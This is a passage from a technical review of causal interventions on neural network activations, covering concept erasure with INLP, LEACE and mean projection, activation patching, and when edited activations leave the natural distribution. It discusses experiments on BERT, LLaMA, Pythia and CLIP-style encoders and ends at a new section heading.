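Training a probe on shuffled labels shows what it scores by chance, about 9% for the eleven languages, and also provides a control direction. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines a direction that encodes whether a name has already appeared in a prompt. Subtracting it made a small language model's predictions steadily worse, while neither random directions nor a direction fitted to shuffled labels had the same effect. Unlike a random direction, the shuffled-label direction comes from the same fitting procedure as the direction being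 tested, so it shares any biases of that procedure.

Directions, probes and covariance matrices need to be fitted on separate data from the data used for evaluation. Probes can memorise their training examples, and the effect on Mahalanobis distance is just as large. If the covariance of 768 normally distributed coordinates is estimated from 1,536 activations, new unedited activations will have an average squared distance about twice that of the original 1,536. Edited activations from new inputs would therefore look off-distribution compared with the fitting sample, even if the edit had done nothing. Related examples should also stay on the same side of the split, as when Punglia and colleagues kept all eleven translations of a problem together.

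The code must read and edit the same vector, which is easy to get wrong. In Mamba, each block returns its own output and the residual stream separately, and the stream it returns does not yet include that output. Jiang found that this stream differs from the true activation by a relative L2 distance of 0.31 in the middle of the network and more than 0.90 at either end. For Pythia, the standard option for saving activations applies the final normalisation to the last entry, so a probe trained on that entry reads a different vector from the one that an edit to the last block changes.

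## When leaving the natural distribution misleads and when it does not

A shift in later activations can be harmless if it doesn't affect what the following layers compute, but it can make an experiment misleading if it triggers computations that those layers never perform on ordinary inputs. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) analyses both cases.

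They tested three kinds of intervention. Mean-difference patching adds the difference between two average activations. Autoencoder reconstruction replaces an activation with a sparse autoencoder's approximation of it. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a rotation of the activation space that isolates the subspace holding some variable, then copies that part of one input's activation into another's. They did not test removal. Their geometric arguments apply to it with some changes, but their measurements may not.

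### Why an edit can leave the natural region

Suppose a layer's natural activations fill a disc of radius r centred on the origin. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) are on its edge. Copying the second coordinate of (0, r) into (r, 0) gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre and therefore outside the disc, even though each coordinate's value occurs naturally.

Other shapes have this problem too. Grant and colleagues prove that a region is safe under every such swap only if it contains all combinations of the values its coordinates can take. This is because swaps can build any such combination. We start from a natural activation with the right first coordinate, copy in the second coordinate from a natural activation that has the right value there, and continue through the last coordinate. If no swap ever leaves the region, the result must be inside it. Among convex regions (those that contain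 the straight line between any two of their points), only boxes with sides parallel to the axes meet this condition.

Unlike swapping, removal gives a coordinate the same value for every input, a case Grant and colleagues do not treat. If natural activations form a ring of radius 1, setting the first coordinate to its mean of zero turns (cos θ, sin θ) into (0, sin θ). The top and bottom points of the ring stay where they were, and all the others land inside it, at an average distance of 1 − 2/π, or 0.36, from the nearest natural activation. If natural activations fill the disc instead, the same edit turns (x, y) into (0, y), which is never further from the centre, so every activation stays inside the disc.

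Convexity alone doesn't guarantee this. The two strongly correlated coordinates in the Mahalanobis example fill a narrow tilted ellipse, which is convex, yet setting the first coordinate of (1, 1) to zero raised its Mahalanobis distance from 1.0 to 7.1. If the label covaries only with the first coordinate, LEACE instead replaces that coordinate with the value the second one predicts, so (1, 1) becomes (0.99, 1) and its Mahalanobis distance stays at 1.0. LEACE is an orthogonal projection in the whitened space, where Mahalanobis distance is ordinary length. It therefore never raises the Mahalanobis distance from the mean on the data it was fitted to, even when it lengthens the original vector. But this guarantee applies only at the edited layer, and it doesn't help on the ring, whose two coordinates are uncorrelated.

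### How far common interventions move activations

For mean-difference patching, Grant and colleagues repeated an experiment by Feng and Steinhardt, who changed how a language model binds entities to attributes. They took activations from 100 contexts and four token positions at each layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For autoencoder reconstruction, they used 2,000 activations from layer 25 of the same model. For DAS, they used 1,000 activations from an earlier study of a Llama-based model. In each case, they computed the earth mover's distance between the intervened activations and a sample of natural activations, then subtracted a baseline, the distance between that sample and the natural activations the intervention was meant to imitate.

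All three interventions moved activations further from the natural sample than the baseline. Other measures, including nearest-neighbour distance and estimated density, also separated the intervened activations from natural ones, though the paper plots these results without listing the values. The autoencoder shifted the activations even though its output is meant to copy them. These results measure distribution shift directly, but only at the point of intervention, not in later layers.

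Some interventions keep activations close to natural ones. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that in the language model Gemma 3, steering, patching and adding noise left activations with a cosine above 0.99 to the unedited ones and a length between 0.91 and 1.10 times the original. Between natural activations from different trials, the length ratio ran from 0.90 to 1.11 (5th to 95th percentile), so the edited lengths look ordinary. The cosine is weaker evidence, because it ran from 0.997 to 1.000 between trials. An edited activation with a cosine of 0.99 would differ in direction from the original more than most natural activations differ from each other.

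*Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), which studies merged language models, reports how much divergence its intervention introduces, as Grant and colleagues recommend. The intervention displaced activations by 1.5–3.6% of their length at depth 3 and by 5.3–14.3% at depth 25. This displacement was 0.06–0.13 times the natural spread between prompts at the early depth and up to 0.60 times at late depths. Between 92% and 99% of the continuation tokens stayed the same, but the paper warns that unchanged behaviour cannot rule out changes that would appear only in other contexts.

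### Divergence that does no harm

The simplest harmless change to an activation is one that leaves the next layer's output the same. The null space of a weight matrix W is the set of vectors v for which Wv = 0. Adding such a vector to an activation h doesn't change the product, since W(h + v) = Wh. In their talk slides, Grant and colleagues use a matrix with rows (1, −1) and (2, −2). The vector (1, 1) is in its null space, because 1 − 1 = 0 and 2 − 2 = 0. An activation could move any distance along (1, 1), even far beyond its natural range, and the matrix would give the same output.

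The behavioural null space is broader because it contains every change that leaves the later computation's output the same, even if some intermediate values differ. For example, if a unit outputs zero for all negative sums, moving its sum from −1 to −5 has no effect. The same can be true of a change that creates an unnatural activation. If later layers use only the sign of a variable b, which is usually near 5 when another variable a is high and near 1 when a is low, then copying b = 1 into an activation where a is high creates a combination that never occurs naturally, but the answer doesn't change because b is still positive.

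In a transformer, removing a direction can affect the output even if that direction lies in the null space of the next weight matrix. The residual stream carries the change forward to later layers, which may use the direction. Removing it also changes how normalisation scales the remaining coordinates, so removing a direction that no later weight matrix uses is strictly harmless only if the rescaling is harmless too.

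Whether a divergence does harm also depends on what the researcher concludes. Grant and colleagues distinguish finding "a computational pathway that does X" from finding "the computational pathway that does X". An unnatural activation can support the first claim, because it shows what the network can do, but not the second. Likewise, if the network stays accurate after part of speech is deleted, it can do the task without part of speech. It may still use part of speech on ordinary inputs, because the edit may have activated a substitute.

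When a researcher removes a direction to test whether it lies in the behavioural null space, moving activations off the natural distribution is part of the test.

### A small network that gives the right answer through the wrong unit

A harmful divergence, in the paper's terms a pernicious one, activates a hidden pathway: a unit, direction or subcircuit that is inactive on natural inputs of the relevant kind but affects the output after an intervention. Grant and colleagues demonstrate this with a network that takes four numbers, h₁ to h₄, and has three hidden units:

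- unit 1 = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- unit 2 = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)
- unit 3 = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The score is the sum of the three units, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two natural activations. Their average is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) for class A and (0, 0, 1, 0.5) for class B, so the mean-difference vector from B to A is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the two class B activations gives the fifth and sixth rows of the table. The last two rows, which are not in the paper, show the class A activations with the third coordinate set to zero.

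| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first case: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second case: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, first case: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, second case: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first case, plus difference: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second case, plus difference: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
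| A, first case, third coordinate removed: (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 1.25 |
| A, second case, third coordinate removed: (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

The patch succeeds in both cases, since both scores become positive. But in the first case the whole score comes from unit 3, which is zero for every natural activation. Someone who looked only at the answers would conclude that the difference vector captures how the network recognises class A.

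Grant and colleagues point out that projecting the patched activation onto the natural region for class A, the line between its two activations, returns unit 3 to zero and leaves the score no longer positive. They take this as confirmation that the divergence caused the success. The test is less decisive than it looks, because the projection gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the class A average, which itself scores zero. The second case projects to the same point and so also fails the test, although it used only unit 1, which natural class A activations use too.

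Removal can also activate unit 3. The third coordinate is 1 for every natural activation, so it carries no information about the class, but setting it to zero raises unit 3 from 0 to 1 for both class A activations. All four classifications stay correct, so an accuracy test would not detect the change. Setting the coordinate to its mean, which is 1, would leave every activation unchanged.

Such a change can affect the answer in some contexts and not others. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a context value v and a last layer that computes three scores:

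- class A: unit 1 + unit 2 + 0.5 × unit 3
- class B: 0.25, whatever the input
- class C: unit 3 + v − 1

The network gives the answer with the highest score, and picks A if A and B tie. For the first patched activation, the scores are 0.25, 0.25 and v − 0.5, so the network answers A when v is at most 0.75 and C when v is higher. On natural activations, unit 3 is zero and C scores v − 1, which exceeds B's 0.25 only when v is above 1.25. The patch looks safe at v = 0.5, but at v = 0.9 it makes the network answer C, which no natural activation would do.

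Removing the third coordinate has the same hidden effect. For the first class A activation, A then scores 0.75 and C scores v, so the answer again switches to C when v exceeds 0.75. A removal study that tested only contexts with v below 0.75 would report no effect. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change. Ruling it out would require testing every context, which is infeasible. They therefore recommend testing interventions in varied contexts and reporting any divergence outside the null space.

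In another example from the paper, the output is y = h₁ − h₂ + 0.5h₃ + 0.5h₄, and h₁ and h₂ are equal on every natural input, so they cancel and never affect y. When the activations are (1, 1, 1, 1), y is 1. Replacing h₂ with 3, a value from another natural activation, changes y to −1 and flips the decision. Removing h₂ can also flip the decision. When the activations are (3, 3, −1, −1), y is −1, and setting h₂ to zero changes it to 2, while setting both h₁ and h₂ to zero leaves it at −1. A researcher who removed only h₂ might conclude that it determines the decision. The paper describes exact cancellation of this kind as unlikely in real networks.

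### Training interventions to stay close

The method that Grant and colleagues propose for reducing divergence is the counterfactual latent loss. DAS normally learns its rotation from behaviour alone: any subspace is acceptable if copying its contents produces the predicted answer. The new loss adds a target for the activation itself. If the patched activation should represent, say, variable values u and w, one averages natural activations that really do have those values and penalises the difference from that average:

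loss = ½‖ĥ − t‖² − ½cos(ĥ, t)

where ĥ is the patched activation and t is the average. In the Llama-based model, adding this loss with a small weight reduced the earth mover's distance while the patched network continued to give the predicted answers about as often as before.

A modified version applies the penalty only within the subspaces that DAS identified as holding the variables. The paper tests it on synthetic data with ten classes on a two-by-five grid and 16 additional dimensions of noise. The earth mover's distance was 0.032 with the behavioural loss and 0.007 with the counterfactual latent loss. The new loss could also improve accuracy when the learned alignment was transferred to classes outside its training set.

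Grant and colleagues used a regression across 30 training runs to test how well the earth mover's distance along the causal directions predicts accuracy on classes outside the training partition. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points lower for each additional 0.1 of distance, and distance accounted for 73% of the variance in accuracy. However, the runs used three different training losses, which may have affected accuracy other than through distance. The residuals are also heavily skewed, which suggests that a few poor runs had a large influence. At the fitted slope, reducing the distance from 0.032 to 0.007 would raise accuracy by less than one percentage point.

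It is not obvious how to apply this loss to removal. Patching aims to produce a state that occurs on real inputs, so researchers can collect natural examples of it. Removing part of speech from BERT aims to produce the state for a word with no part of speech, and no input contains such a word. If the feature to remove is an object in a photograph, a similar photograph without the object might serve as the natural example.

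Grant and colleagues present the loss as a first step. It reduces all divergence along the causal subspaces without determining which divergence is harmful, and they acknowledge that there is still no principled method for classifying harmful divergence. They also argue that no one can make a complete list of harmless divergences without reference to the claim being tested.

### Trying to detect the harmful cases

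The paper offers a test for situations where only changes outside the behavioural null space count as harmful. The test estimates the local shape of the natural activations from the intervened activation's nearest neighbours and isolates the part of the edit that lies outside that shape. It then adds that part to many other natural activations. If the output hardly changes for any of them, the test classifies the divergence as harmless. It can still miss dormant changes if the evaluation set lacks the contexts that trigger them.

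Liu and Chen evaluated the test proposed by Grant and colleagues, along with several distance measures, on networks into which they had built hidden pathways. In a synthetic classifier, they set each method's threshold to catch 90% of the harmful cases. Disttance measures at the edited layer then also flagged between 93% and 100% of harmless null-space changes, while the test flagged 4%.

They then added pathways to four language models of up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every benchmark prompt, so the models' answers did not change. Switching the pathways off after an intervention showed whether the intervention's success depended on them. The experiments covered 1,405,500 interventions, mostly forms of patching, on two tasks. One task was choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, and the other was choosing between "he" and "she".

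Among the interventions that produced the expected answer, distance from natural activations poorly predicted which ones had used a planted pathway. Liu and Chen score each detector by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen success through a planted pathway above one through the right mechanism, so 0.5 is chance. On the pronoun task, nearest-neighbour and local-shape distances scored between 0.21 and 0.46, so successes through a planted pathway tended to be closer to the natural activations. Neither measure exceeded 0.62 on any task. The test that had worked well on the synthetic classifier gave inconsistent results here.

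Their own method instead forces each neuron in the later layers to stay within the range it has on natural runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the decision disappears. It scored at least 0.82 when a pathway pushed individual neurons out of their ranges. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. First projecting the later activations onto nearby natural ones helped in only some of these cases, and Liu and Chen describe this kind of pathway as an open problem.

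The planted pathways show that this can happen but not how often it happens in ordinary networks. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their natural ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% on the agreement task for a version of DAS that could not use the subspace containing the real signal. DAS searches for a subspace that produces the desired answer, so it is probably more likely to find a hidden pathway than methods like INLP and LEACE, which fit directions to labels without using the network's output.

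### Nearly harmless removal from image-text encoders

Two studies of encoders that match images with text report removals that have very little effect on performance. Both edit the output embedding, the final vector an encoder produces. No layers follow it, so the edit cannot activate a hidden pathway. The embedding is only compared with other vectors, usually by the cosine of the angle between them.

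The first concerns CLIP and SigLIP, two families of models that pair an image encoder with a text encoder and give an image and its caption similar embeddings. In *Your CLIP has 164 dimensions of noise*, Grzywaczewski, Płudowski and Biecek (2026) computed the covariance of image embeddings and of caption embeddings, scaled each to a total variance of 1 and averaged the two. When the directions are sorted by variance, the variance drops sharply at a certain point, and they call the directions past the drop noise. They removed these directions by orthogonal projection and tested the models on ImageNet, where a model classifies a picture by finding the class name with the closest embedding. The table gives the percentage of pictures for which the right class was among the top five. The random column gives the average over 500 trials, each of which removed the same number of directions chosen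 at random.

| Encoder | Directions removed | Unedited | Noise removed | Random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 21 of 512 | 88.5 | 88.5 | 87.9 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 14 of 512 | 85.2 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 164 of 768 | 91.2 | 91.1 | 89.3 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 118 of 768 | 92.7 | 92.6 | 91.9 |
| SigLIP2 ViT-B/16 | 185 of 768 | 88.0 | 88.0 | 85.2 |
| SigLIP2 ViT-L/16 | 405 of 1,024 | 89.0 | 88.4 | 83.9 |

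Removing 40% of the last encoder's directions lowered its accuracy by 0.6 percentage points. The drop was probably small for a reason similar to the null-space argument. A direction contributes to a class's score in proportion to the component of the class name's embedding along it. If that component is about the same for every class name, removing the direction shifts every score by about the same amount and largely preserves the ranking.

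However, the random control is not matched for variance. The cut-off is roughly 0.025% of the total variance per direction, so the 164 directions removed from CLIP ViT-L/14 together hold at most about 4%, while 164 random directions hold 21% on average. The comparison shows that low-variance directions matter less than average ones, but not that these directions matter less than others with equally little variance.

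Some images do extend along these directions. In CLIP ViT-L/14, the images that extended furthest were mostly placeholders for unavailable images. When Grzywaczewski and colleagues estimated the image covariance from ImageNet alone, stills from Marvel films appeared instead, perhaps because ImageNet is older than the films. Removing such a direction can therefore be harmless on a benchmark and still affect inputs that the benchmark lacks.

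Removing the noise directions also raised the average cosine similarity between images and their captions, by at most 0.016. This does not necessarily mean better matching, since the similarity between images and the wrong captions could also have risen. All of these results are task performance or similarity scores, which do not measure whether the projected embeddings resemble natural ones.

The second study removed a property that a classifier could read almost perfectly. Multilingual encoders retrieve captions much less accurately in languages with little training data, such as Swahili and Telugu, and one explanation is that information about the language crowds out information about the content. Han, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?*, tested this on MetaCLIP-2 and SigLIP-2. A linear classifier identified which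 of 13 languages a caption was in more than 99% of the time. After LEACE, a refitted classifier was right 3–5% of the time, against a chance level of 7.7%. (It can fall below chance because they fitted LEACE and the classifier on different datasets.)

The share of images for which the correct caption ranked first changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. For the five low-resource languages, it went from 44.1% to 43.0% in MetaCLIP-2 and from 21.7% to 21.6% in SigLIP-2. Removing 12 random directions gave 43.6% and 21.8%. INLP, which removed up to 128 directions, lowered the classifier's accuracy only to between 37% and 50%, and average retrieval changed by no more than 2.2 points in any language group. This is good evidence that linearly readable language information in the embedding does not cause the retrieval gap. Nonlinear language information might still cause it, since an attempt to erase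 that information failed.

Editing the same text encoders a few blocks earlier had large effects. These encoders compute a caption's embedding from the token that marks its end. Han and colleagues replaced that token's activation with the one from an English translation of the caption, then let three more blocks run as usual. No ordinary input would produce an English end token among Swahili words, yet the later blocks handled it well, and Swahili retrieval in MetaCLIP-2 rose from 22.1% to 69.1%.

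Other replacements were destructive. For the five low-resource languages in MetaCLIP-2, a random vector of matched length reduced retrieval to 1.6%, and an end-token activation from an unrelated English caption reduced it to 7.7%. The English activation is a natural vector on its own, so most of the damage from the random vector could come from losing the caption's content rather than from leaving the natural distribution.

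## Language models: removing grammatical properties from one layer and from all layers

Many of the words BERT has to predict are hard to choose without some grammar. Elazar and colleagues tested which grammatical properties its predictions depend on. They removed each property from the last layer, then from earlier layers, where they could check whether it reappeared in later layers.

### Removal from BERT's last layer

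They chose six properties. Coarse part of speech has 12 tags, such as noun and determiner, and fine part of speech has 45. The 41 dependency labels give a word's grammatical role, such as subject or object. Named-entity labels mark names, such as those of people and places, and the last two properties are whether a phrase starts at a word and whether one ends there. For each property, they ran INLP on the final activations and passed the projected activations to the layer that predicts words.

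The experiment had two versions. In the unmasked version, every word is visible, so predicting the word at a position is close to copying it, and BERT gets 94% right. In the masked version, which resembles BERT's training, the word to be predicted is hidden, and BERT gets 57% right.

Besides the random control, Elazar and colleagues ran a selectivity control to test whether INLP removed more than the intended property. They attached a 32-number vector identifying the correct label to each projected activation, then retrained the word-prediction layer. If this restores accuracy, losing the label is enough to explain the damage. The table gives the percentage of words predicted correctly in the unmasked version.

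| Property | Directions removed | After removal | After random removal | After removal, with labels supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
| Fine part of speech | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Named entities | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
| Phrase start | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| Phrase end | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |

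Retraining with the labels raises the unedited network's score by three or four points, so full restoration would mean a score of about 97 or 98. The edited network reaches that score with coarse part-of-speech labels. It falls about five points short with fine part-of-speech labels and more than twenty short with dependency labels, so removing those two properties with INLP also removed other information that BERT needed.

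Removing information about phrase boundaries from this layer made no difference to word prediction, although a probe could identify the boundaries with 83–85% accuracy, compared with about 59% for always guessing the most common label. Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with how much removal harmed word prediction.

Removing part of speech also causes the kind of errors expected from losing that information. In the masked version, accuracy fell from 78.0% to 4.3% on conjunctions and from 82.3% to 16.6% on determiners, but only from 42.9% to 34.3% on nouns. BERT began to put content words where function words belonged, such as "rotate" for "and" and "final" for "a". Among 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, it predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the removal and 3,982 times after. Removing random directions instead left accuracy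 at 83.5% on determiners and 72.9% on conjunctions.

All of this is evidence from task error. Only the word-prediction layer follows the edit, so it gives no information about later activations.

### Where part of speech comes back

To test for recovery, Elazar and colleagues removed a property at one layer, ran the rest of BERT, and trained a new probe on every later layer. They repeated this for each layer, using the four properties that INLP can erase without deleting most of the space: coarse part of speech, named entities, phrase start and phrase end. Since INLP leaves linear classifiers at the edited layer close to the majority guess, a successful probe at a later layer is evidence that the model recovered the property, at least in linearly readable form.

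In the unmasked version, BERT recovered most of the part-of-speech information when it was removed early. After removal at any of the first seven layers, probes on later layers scored 5.7 to 12.7 points below their usual accuracy. Their usual accuracy is above 80% at every layer, so they still scored at least 67%, compared with 31.8% for always guessing the most common tag. After removal in the second part of the network, accuracy fell by 16.6 to 46.4 points.

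A likely reason is that the activation still identifies the word. After coarse part of speech was removed from the last layer, BERT still predicted 61.9% of the visible words correctly. If a vector still identifies the word "door", a later layer can recompute that the word is a noun, and an earlier removal leaves more layers that can do this. Elazar and colleagues do not test this explanation.

The masked version showed the opposite trend, with BERT recovering part of speech less well after removal from the lower layers than from the upper ones. Removal at layer 2 was the most damaging case the paper reports. Probes on the later layers then scored between 32.7% and 42.1%, so some were barely better than guessing. Because the word is masked, later layers have to recompute the tag from the surrounding words, and the projection apparently changed those words' activations as well, since the paper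 exempts only BERT's special marker tokens. By the upper layers, the masked token's activation probably already narrows down the missing word, so later layers could use it to recompute the tag.

The results for the other three properties agree only in part. In the unmasked version, all three were harder to recover after removal from the upper layers. In the masked version, named entities behaved like part of speech, phrase starts were hardest to recover after removal from the upper layers, and phrase ends were easiest to recover after removal from the middle ones. Elazar and colleagues advise against comparing the two versions directly, because INLP removed different numbers of directions in each. They also measure the losses against ordinary probing, not probing after random removals, so some of the loss may come from deleting that many directions, whichever they are.

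The effect on word prediction fits the recovery results quite well. In the unmasked version, removing part of speech harmed prediction most at layer 11, where it lowered performance by 41.0 points and BERT had almost no layers left to recover the property. In the masked version, the harm was greatest around layer 3, where recovery was poor, and at layer 12, after which no recovery is possible.

### Recovery from other words

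A property can also come back from tokens that nobody edited. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) shows this for grammatical number (singular or plural) in BERT. The model fills in the blank in sentences such as "The boy that holds the keys ___ to the movies", where it should prefer "goes" to "go". The researchers used INLP to erase number at one position, either the noun ("boy") or the masked verb, and then trained probes at the verb's position in the later layers.

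Erasing grammatical number at the noun lowered task accuracy only when done at layer 8 or earlier. Erasing it at the masked verb lowered accuracy only after layer 9. The natural interpretation is that the earlier layers copy number from the rest of the sentence to the verb's position, which replaces whatever an early edit deletes there. Once this transfer has finished, number deleted at the verb is not replaced, and deleting it at the noun no longer affects accuracy. The probes support this interpretation, since the edits that lowered task accuracy were also the ones after which number stayed unreadable at the verb's position.

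Lasri and colleagues traced how number information travels from the noun to the verb by blocking attention between chosen tokens. Accuracy fell by about 10 points when they stopped only the masked verb from attending to the noun, even over a long range of layers. It fell by up to about 40 points when they stopped every token from attending to the noun, with the largest drop when the block covered layers 2 to 8. Much of the number information therefore reaches the verb through intermediate words. Blocking attention in a single layer had almost no effect.

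They also used the projections as controls for each other. BERT encodes number along different directions for nouns and verbs, so they applied the verb's projection to the noun and the noun's projection to the masked verb. Neither did much harm. Unlike random directions, these directions come from the same fitting procedure and concern the same property, so the main effect is less likely to be general damage from INLP.

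The two studies edit different numbers of tokens, which may explain why their results for masked words seem to conflict. BERT recovers grammatical number at a masked verb after an early edit because the noun's representation still encodes it. An edit that also removes the property from the surrounding words, as the one by Elazar and colleagues apparently did, leaves the model much less to recover it from.

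### Repeating the test with smaller edits

INLP removes far more directions than linear erasure requires. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the last-layer experiment for three of the six properties. INLP removed 779 directions for dependency labels, 765 for fine part of speech and 240 for coarse part of speech. Mean projection and LEACE each removed 41, 45 and 12, respectively. The table gives word-prediction accuracy in the unmasked version, where the unedited network scores 94.1%.

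| Edit | Dependency labels | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7 | 14.6 | 73.0 |
| As many random directions | 4.7 | 4.9 | 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 79.5 | 65.4 | 86.9 |
| As many random directions | 94.0 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| LEACE | 86.8 | 71.0 | 90.2 |
| As many random directions | 93.7 | 94.0 | 94.0 |

INLP fails the random control for dependency labels and fine part of speech, because removing random directions did more damage than removing the ones found with INLP. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues conclude that INLP cannot link either property to BERT's behaviour. Mean projection and LEACE pass the control for all three properties.

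Neither control is a fair match, however. BERT's activations have only 768 dimensions, so 779 random directions almost certainly span the whole space, and removing them deletes the entire activation. Removing 765 leaves three dimensions. INLP's own directions must overlap, because the number of independent dimensions in the test activations fell by only 629 and 617, from 739. In both cases the random edit removed more than INLP did. (These counts are approximate. For mean projection on coarse tags the paper reports an increase of 17, which no linear projection can produce.)

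The number of directions removed also explains most of the disagreement with the 2020 result for fine part of speech. Accuracy after INLP was similar in the two studies (12.3% and 14.6%), but accuracy in the control, which removes random directions, fell from 56.5% with 585 directions to 4.9% with 765. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute the extra directions to chance factors in INLP, such as how its classifiers are initialised.

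The controls for the other two methods have the opposite problem, because they change the activations too little. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues measured the cosine between each activation and its edited version. For dependency labels, it averaged 0.83 after mean projection and 0.97 after removing 41 random directions. For an orthogonal projection, the squared cosine is the share of squared length that remains, so mean projection removed roughly 31% of the squared length and the random edit about 6%. Some of the difference in accuracy may therefore come from the size of the edit.

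The selectivity control is more convincing. With the correct labels supplied, accuracy after INLP was 87.1%, 92.2% and 96.6% for the three properties, in the order of the table. After mean projection or LEACE, it was between 96.6% and 96.8% for all three. The smaller edits evidently left intact the other information BERT uses.

The estimates of how much each property matters change most. Elazar and colleagues found that removing dependency labels with INLP lowered accuracy by 87 points. The drop is 14.6 points with mean projection and 7.3 with LEACE, so most of the original drop came from other information that INLP also removed. The order changes too, with fine part of speech now mattering more than dependency labels. The masked version shows the same pattern. The finding about function words still holds, since mean projection lowered accuracy on determiners by 67.7 points and left verbs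 unchanged. These results come from a single run, though the paper reports similar results in some repeat runs.

The cosines directly measure how far the edit moved the activations, but not whether the edited activations resemble those the model normally produces. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues edited only the last layer, so the recovery experiment still depends on INLP.

*LEACE* tests earlier layers with the gentler method, but measures only word prediction. It erased coarse part of speech from one layer of BERT at a time, with all words visible. The effect was mild up to layer 8 and largest at layer 11, whereas INLP had its largest effect at layer 6. The paper interprets this as evidence that part of speech has its causal effect mainly at layer 11. Another explanation is that later layers may rebuild the erased information. If they can do so after INLP has removed hundreds of dimensions from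 an early layer, it should be easier after LEACE has removed 17. BERT could then rely on part of speech in the early layers even though erasing it from one of them does little harm. Probing the layers after a LEACE edit would help to decide between the two explanations.

### Erasing part of speech at every layer

Erasing a property again at each later layer can stop those layers from restoring it. INLP is too destructive for this because applying it at several layers reduces a transformer's output to gibberish. *LEACE* proposes concept scrubbing, which applies a separate LEACE edit at every layer.

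Editing one layer changes the activations at every later layer, so edits fitted to those layers in the unedited network may no longer match when all the edits are switched on together. Suppose that at layer 2 of the unedited network, two classes have average activations of (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the coordinates are uncorrelated. The edit fitted there removes the first coordinate. With layer 1 edited, layer 2 might rebuild part of the property along another direction, with class averages of (0.2, 0.5) and (−0.2, −0.5). The old layer 2 edit turns these into (0, 0.5) and (0, −0.5), so a linear classifier can still tell the classes apart.

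Concept scrubbing therefore fits the edits in order:

1. Compute the activations that enter the first layer for a large sample of text, and fit LEACE to them.
2. Apply that edit, and run the layer on the edited activations.
3. Fit a new LEACE edit to the activations that come out, apply it, and run the next layer.
4. Continue to the last layer, and save all the edits for use on new text.

When LEACE is applied layer by layer, each edit is fitted to the mean and covariance of activations that earlier edits have already changed. This guarantees that no linear classifier can read the property at any edited point, on the data used for fitting, but it doesn't keep the activations close to those in the unedited model. LEACE doesn't change the mean of the activations it edits, so if the mean has already shifted from its value in the unedited model, the next edit preserves that shift.

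The experiments used seven language models from Meta's LLaMA and EleutherAI's Pythia families. These models read text from left to right and predict the next token, so the results may not carry over to encoders such as BERT. An automatic tagger supplied the parts of speech. The edits changed the input of each transformer block, just after normalisation. *LEACE* fitted them on about 4.2 million tokens and tested them on another 4.2 million.

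The table shows the prediction loss in bits per byte of text (lower is better), though the paper labels it perplexity. SAL is an earlier method that also blocks linear classifiers but doesn't account for correlations between coordinates. The random control removed a random subspace of the same dimension at every layer, using a new one for each batch of text. The last column is the loss from predicting tokens by their overall frequency, without using context.

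| Model | Unedited | Random | LEACE | SAL | Frequency only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

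Scrubbing part of speech more than doubled the loss in every model, while removing random subspaces hardly changed it. The paper presents this as strong evidence that the models rely on linearly encoded part of speech. It also says that SAL alone would have exaggerated the effect. The random subspaces matched the real ones in dimension but not in variance, so this comparison has the same weakness as the mean projection comparison.

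The comparison with token frequencies suggests that LEACE exaggerates the effect as well, at least in Pythia. Three of the four Pythia models did worse after scrubbing than a method that ignores the context completely. Losing part of speech shouldn't do that on its own, since a network that knew nothing about the context could still fall back on frequencies. The edits must have disrupted something else. Off-distribution activations in the later layers would be one explanation, and the runaway activation lengths in the paper's early experiments make it plausible, but a prediction loss cannot confirm it. (Scrubbing has also been tried on speech encoders, which the next section covers.)

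### Three concepts in BERT, one direction each

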